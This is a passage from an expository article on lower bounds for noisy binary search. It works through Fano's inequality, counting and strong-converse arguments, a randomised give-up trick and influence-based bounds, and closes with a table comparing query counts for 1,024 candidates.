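*Fano's inequality* bounds what remains. Suppose the learner's guess is wrong with probability δ, and a friend who knows J wants to correct it. The friend has to say whether the guess is right, which takes H(δ) bits. If it is wrong, the friend must also say which of the other N − 1 candidates is the favourite, which takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits. So

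log₂ N ≤ T · I(p) + H(δ) + δ · log₂(N − 1),

and therefore

T ≥ (log₂ N − H(δ) − δ log₂(N − 1)) / I(p) ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ N − 1) / I(p).

For the running example, the middle expression is 35.3. It also bounds the average number of questions when the learner uses a stopping rule, because question t then contributes at most I(p) times the probability that the learner asks it.

Gretta and Price reach a similar bound by turning the search into a way of sending messages. Only the sender knows J, but the sender and receiver both run the same search procedure. For each question, the sender transmits the right answer over a noisy line and sees what arrives, so both choose the same next question. At the end, the receiver knows J. A procedure that needed too few questions would therefore exceed the capacity of the line, which Claude Shannon proved impossible even with this kind of feedback. Their version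 also covers targets other than 1/2.

*Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) uses Fano's inequality to show that a class of optimisation problems is hard. The proof embeds a noisy search among M positions in the problem, with a margin of only 1/(8M) for every comparison. Each answer then carries at most 1/(4M²) nats of information, so any method that finds the position with probability 3/4 needs on the order of M² log M answers. For M = 1,024, that means at least 19 million answers.

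### Nearly the full count, nearly every time

Fano's inequality gives a weak bound when the learner is allowed to fail often. With 1,024 candidates and 18 questions, half of the floor, it implies only that the learner fails at least 40% of the time. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and 180 questions, again half of the floor, it implies a failure rate of at least 49%.

Counting answer sequences gives a much stronger bound. A session of T yes-or-no answers can produce 2^T sequences, and the learner assigns each one to one of the N candidates, so a candidate gets 2^T/N sequences on average. For a given favourite, each sequence corresponds to exactly one pattern of right and wrong answers. The learner does best if each candidate's sequences correspond to the patterns with the fewest errors, so its chance of success is at most the total probability of the 2^T/N most likely error patterns.

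With 18 questions and 1,024 candidates, these are 256 of the 262,144 patterns, consisting of all those with at most two errors and 84 of those with three. Their total probability is 0.295, so the learner fails at least 70% of the time. With 180 questions and 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the chance of success is below 0.0002.

The same count gives a stronger lower bound when the number of questions is fixed. In the running example, the failure probability after 70 answers is at least 0.011, so a learner that always asks the same number of yes-or-no questions needs at least 71. This is about twice the lower bound on the average number of questions.

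Gretta and Price prove a general result of this kind for learners that choose when to stop. Take any procedure that is right with probability at least 1 − δ, and any small fixed share γ. With probability close to 1 − δ, the procedure must ask at least

(1 − γ) · log₂ N / I(p)

questions. For a fixed margin, the gap between this probability and 1 − δ vanishes as the list grows.

To prove it, suppose a procedure finishes below that count with probability δ + β. A second procedure stops every session at that count and has the learner guess if the first hasn't finished. It fails only if the first would have failed or run past the count, which has probability at most δ + (1 − δ − β) = 1 − β. So the second procedure succeeds with probability at least β while sending information faster than the line's capacity. By Shannon's strong converse theorem, the chance of success at such a rate goes to zero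 as messages get longer, so β must go to zero too.

### Giving up at random

The bound on the average number of questions contains a factor of 1 − δ, which a learner can exploit by deciding at random, before the session, whether to ask anything. With probability slightly below δ, it asks nothing and names a random candidate. Otherwise it runs a normal search with a much smaller failure probability. The total risk stays below δ, and when the list is long, the average number of questions falls to nearly 1 − δ times what it would otherwise be.

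Dereniowski and colleagues trace this device to Ben Or and Hassidim. Gretta and Price use it as well, and they named their version SillyBayesianScreeningSearch.

Suppose δ is 0.5 and there are 1,024 candidates. Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound gives an average of about 47 questions for an ordinary search at p = 0.2. A learner that gives up immediately with 45% of respondents, and otherwise searches with failure probability 0.05, averages about 32. That is below 10/I(p) = 36 only because those respondents answer nothing and get a useless result. The others answer about 59 questions instead of 47.

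At δ = 0.01, the device raises the average number of queries on a list this short from 67 to 78, because the learner gives up with probability 0.009 and has to search with failure probability 0.001 the rest of the time.

A low average number of queries can therefore mean that the learner gives up on some people. The strong converse rules out this explanation because it concerns how often the learner needs nearly the full number of queries.

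### When the answer is a single bit

The bounds so far are based on how much information the final result contains, so they are nearly useless for yes-or-no results. For example, finding out whether someone likes an even number of n films takes on the order of n log n questions, but the bound is only one bit divided by I(0.2), or 3.6 questions.

In June 2026, Gu and colleagues proved a general theorem that implies their I log I bound, where I is the total influence, and covers most of the earlier results for such functions. In *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025), they had conjectured the bound but proved it only when I is close to its maximum.

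The new proof draws a graph with one node for each possible input, meaning each list of liked and disliked films. An edge joins two inputs that differ in one film and have different results. Now choose a set of inputs and keep only the edges between them. If every chosen input has at least d₁ of these edges, and a constant share of the edges have an end with at least d₂, any procedure with failure probability at most 1/3 needs order

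d₂ · log(1 + d₁)

questions. The result depends on a good choice of inputs:

- *Is the number of liked films even?* Changing any film changes the result, so every input has n edges. The bound is n log n.
- *Does the person like any film?* Take the input with no liked films and the n inputs with exactly one. The first has n edges and each of the others has one, so the bound is only n.
- *Does the person like at least k films, for k up to n/2?* Take the inputs with k − 1 or k liked films. They have n − k + 1 and k edges, which gives order n log k.

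The conjecture follows because the average number of edges per input is exactly I, and every graph contains a part in which each node has at least half the original average number of edges per node.

To prove the main bound, Gu and colleagues give the learner an easier task. The learner first asks about every film a small multiple of log d₁ times, then receives some information without asking for it, and finally asks a small multiple of d₂ questions with guaranteed correct answers. A noisy procedure that beat the bound could ask about only a few films more often than the first stage allows. The learner with the easier task could imitate that procedure by using its exact questions on those films, so it is enough to show that this learner still fails.

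Gu and colleagues arrange the free information so that the learner now knows nearly all of one kind of film, say the liked ones, and hardly any of the others. A few liked films remain hidden among many disliked ones. Every edge between the inputs that are still possible joins a "yes" to a "no". They weight the edges and show that the total weight is large, while hardly any input has a large share of it. "Yes" and "no" must then both still have substantial probability, and the learner asks too few exact questions to change that.

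The method also simplifies older proofs. The 2025 paper needed five pages on the structure of random spanning trees to handle the question of whether a network is connected, and the new argument avoids them. However, the theorem can never give a bound above order s log s, where s is the largest number of edges at any input, and some functions need more questions than that even with perfect answers. The theorem also doesn't specify the constants and fixes the failure probability at 1/3, so it can't be used to calculate how many questions a particular session needs.

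### The running example in one table

All the figures below are for 1,024 candidates, p = 0.2 and δ = 0.01.

| Procedure | Questions | Kind of count | Replies | Assumption about errors and favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Hoeffding's bound | 390 | guaranteed | plain comparisons | error rate at most 0.2 |
| Repetition, relative-entropy bound | 310 | guaranteed | plain comparisons | error rate at most 0.2 |
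| Weights, fixed budget, Hoeffding's bound | 248 | guaranteed | plain comparisons | error rate at most 0.2 |
| Weights, fixed budget, Hoeffding's bound | 184 | guaranteed | confirm or correct | error rate at most 0.2 |
| Each comparison stops at a lead of five | about 83 | average | plain comparisons | error rate at most 0.2 |
| Burnashev and Zigangirov's search | about 67 | average | plain comparisons | error rate exactly 0.2, all favourites equally likely |
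| Weights, stop when one candidate has 99% | about 63 | average | confirm or correct | error rate exactly 0.2, all favourites equally likely |
| Floor for fixed budgets | 71 | guaranteed | any yes-or-no question | error rate exactly 0.2 |
| Information floor, log₂ N / I(p) | 36 | average | any yes-or-no question | error rate exactly 0.2 |

The figures 390 and 310 come from two proofs about the same procedure.

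The drop from 310 to 184 comes partly from weighting and partly from assuming that the person can confirm a proposal. The figures are 390 and 248 when both are for plain comparisons and use Hoeffding's inequality.

The 83 and the 63 are averages, so a designer could not promise a respondent either number as a maximum. The procedure behind the 83 keeps the risk below 0.01 for every favourite, but those behind the 63 and the 67 keep it below 0.01 only on average over all favourites. On a scale, the random shift described earlier removes this limitation but adds on the order of log(1/δ)/I(p) questions, according to Dereniowski and colleagues.

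The floor of 36 strictly applies only to yes-or-no answers. For replies that can also confirm a proposal, Gao and colleagues rely on a lower bound with the same leading term but an unspecified correction, so 36 is only a rough floor for the 184 and the 63. Both floors also assume that the person actually errs 20% of the time. The learner might need fewer questions with a more reliable respondent, if it could detect that reliability with few extra questions.
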